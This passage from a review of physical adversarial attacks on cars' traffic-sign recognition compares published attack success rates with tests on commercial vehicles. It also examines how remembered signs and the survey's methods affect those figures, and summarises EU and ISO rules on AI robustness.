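Each rate comes from ten runs, and the 10% result needed an extra smoothness term. The attacker had full access to the detector. The original attacks therefore failed because they were designed for the wrong distances, and their failure is not evidence that tracking and planning make a car safe.

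Even the original attacks caused violations under other settings. At 56 km/h, the unmodified FTE attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At the gentler rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack is strongest.

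With an existing attack that uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt, collisions with simulated pedestrians also occurred in 47% of runs on average. With the redesigned version, the rate was 82%. The published table has no collision rate for ordinary clothes, so it's unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

The simulation treated frames within each distance range as independent, so it probably underestimates how often long runs of misses occur. It also used only the camera to find the sign.

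### Tests on commercial cars

The same team later tested four commercially available car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented, for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They don't identify the four, but say they are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The tests used RP2, SIB and FTE to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from cars. Each attack was developed separately on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

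| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and neither attack hid the speed-limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published rate but was the only attack that never worked in these tests, despite an earlier report of success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

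With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The cars also drove at only 8 km/h for safety. Covering the last 50 metres takes 22 seconds at that speed but 4.5 seconds at 40 km/h, so the slow test gave the cars many more chances to detect the sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so it is better read as an upper limit.

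These tests covered only hidden signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs, altered so that the system would misclassify them, consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The attackers had no access to the system's model. Both studies targeted the car's sign recognition, so a driver who reads the sign can still correct the mistake.

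### What remembered signs change

Wang and colleagues found that some cars store a sign's position. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored in every trial. The calculation for 60 missed frames doesn't apply to these cars, because a detected sign stays in memory even if it goes undetected in every later frame.

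To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must prevent every detection long enough to be stored. To create a false sign, it needs only one. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a detection. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) chances to store the sign. If the distance has n equal segments with success rates f₁ to fₙ, the chances of success for the whole system are

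- hiding: Π fᵢ^(m/n);
- creating: 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n).

A car travelling at 40 km/h that detects a sign from 28 metres, and needs half a second to store it in memory, has about five half-second segments before it reaches the sign. A hiding attack must succeed in all five, while a creating attack needs to succeed in only one. If each attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each segment, the hiding attack succeeds overall 3% of the time and the creating attack 97%. Adding this kind of memory therefore makes real signs harder to hide but false signs easier to create.

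Wang and colleagues measured the segment rates with printed stop signs and full access to the detectors. Under the formula, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. When they used SIB to create false signs instead, its rate under the formula was 87.6%, and averaged 64.2% against six detectors it wasn't designed for. They didn't test false signs on the four cars.

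The formula multiplies the segment rates as if they were independent, so it has the same weakness as the frame calculation. Memory also doesn't explain the results on the cars well. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. Wang and colleagues say only that memory may be a major factor. Differences between the surrogate detectors and the cars' own models could also explain much of the attacks' failure.

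### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

Li and colleagues survey over 170 papers and list one success rate for each attack. They searched leading conferences and journals from recent years and chose highly cited or representative work, which favours influential attacks over failed attempts and repeat tests.

The survey reports the best result of the hardest attack in each paper, counting black-box attacks as harder than white-box ones and targeted attacks as harder than untargeted ones. This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds 99% of the time with full access to the model and 40% on an unseen model, while attack B was tested only with full access and succeeded 95% of the time. The survey would list 40% for A and 95% for B, even though A did better in the only test they share.

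The rates for physical attacks also count different things:

| Attack | Listed rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign (RP2) | 84.8% | a frame labelled as a speed limit |
| 3D-printed turtle | 82.0% | a photograph labelled "rifle" |
| Car camouflage (FCA) | 60.0% | a detector missing the car |
| Patch on the road | 97.5% | a simulated drive that leaves the lane |

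Only the last of these measures what a vehicle does. The others differ in model, goal and viewing conditions, so a 20-point gap between two rows does not show which attack is more dangerous.

Some entries don't follow the rule or appear to be wrong. In the survey's text, one universal perturbation transfers to other models 40% to 60% of the time, but the table lists 93.7%. For an attack called DAA, the table lists a success rate of 45.0%, but according to the text, the attack reduced a defended network's accuracy to 44.71%. The table's figure appears to be the share of images the network still got right, in which case the error rate was about 55%.

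### How the surveys differ

Li and colleagues describe their survey as the first to organise attacks on 3D models systematically. They say earlier surveys left out 3D and colour attacks, concentrated on defences, or treated adversarial examples as one threat among many. Their survey covers attack methods more broadly but ends in 2023, before the tests on commercial cars and most of the work on driving systems that follow written signs.

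Several other surveys cited in earlier sections are narrower and go deeper into vehicles.

| Survey | Scope | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2D and 3D attacks, over 170 papers | comparing attack methods |
| Kim and Kaur | lidar-based perception | lidar attacks and defences |
| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | 237 works, 79 of them on autonomous systems | separating vehicle research from general computer vision |
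| Gupta and Passerone | vision systems in vehicles | attackers' access, including to data and hardware |
| Khan and colleagues | 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception | checking whether claims about sensor fusion have evidence |

Adding up the papers covered by these surveys would count many studies more than once. If the original researchers tested only a model, the surveys provide no way to convert an attack success rate per frame into an accident rate.

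### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It sets no maximum success rate for such attacks.

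It does not apply directly to most cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval law. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The Act's high-risk list includes face recognition that identifies people remotely, but that entry excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock.

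An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

In the EU, UN Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test their protective measures and monitor attacks after sale. Its list of example threats doesn't include adversarial examples, so whether a manufacturer tests for altered signs depends on its own risk assessment and on the approval authority. The United States, where Wang and colleagues tested their four cars, does not apply this regulation.

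ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers vehicle-level hazards caused by inadequate AI outputs, design errors and random hardware faults. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. An altered stop sign involves both standards, because the attacker exploits a weakness in the model that may also cause errors without an attack.
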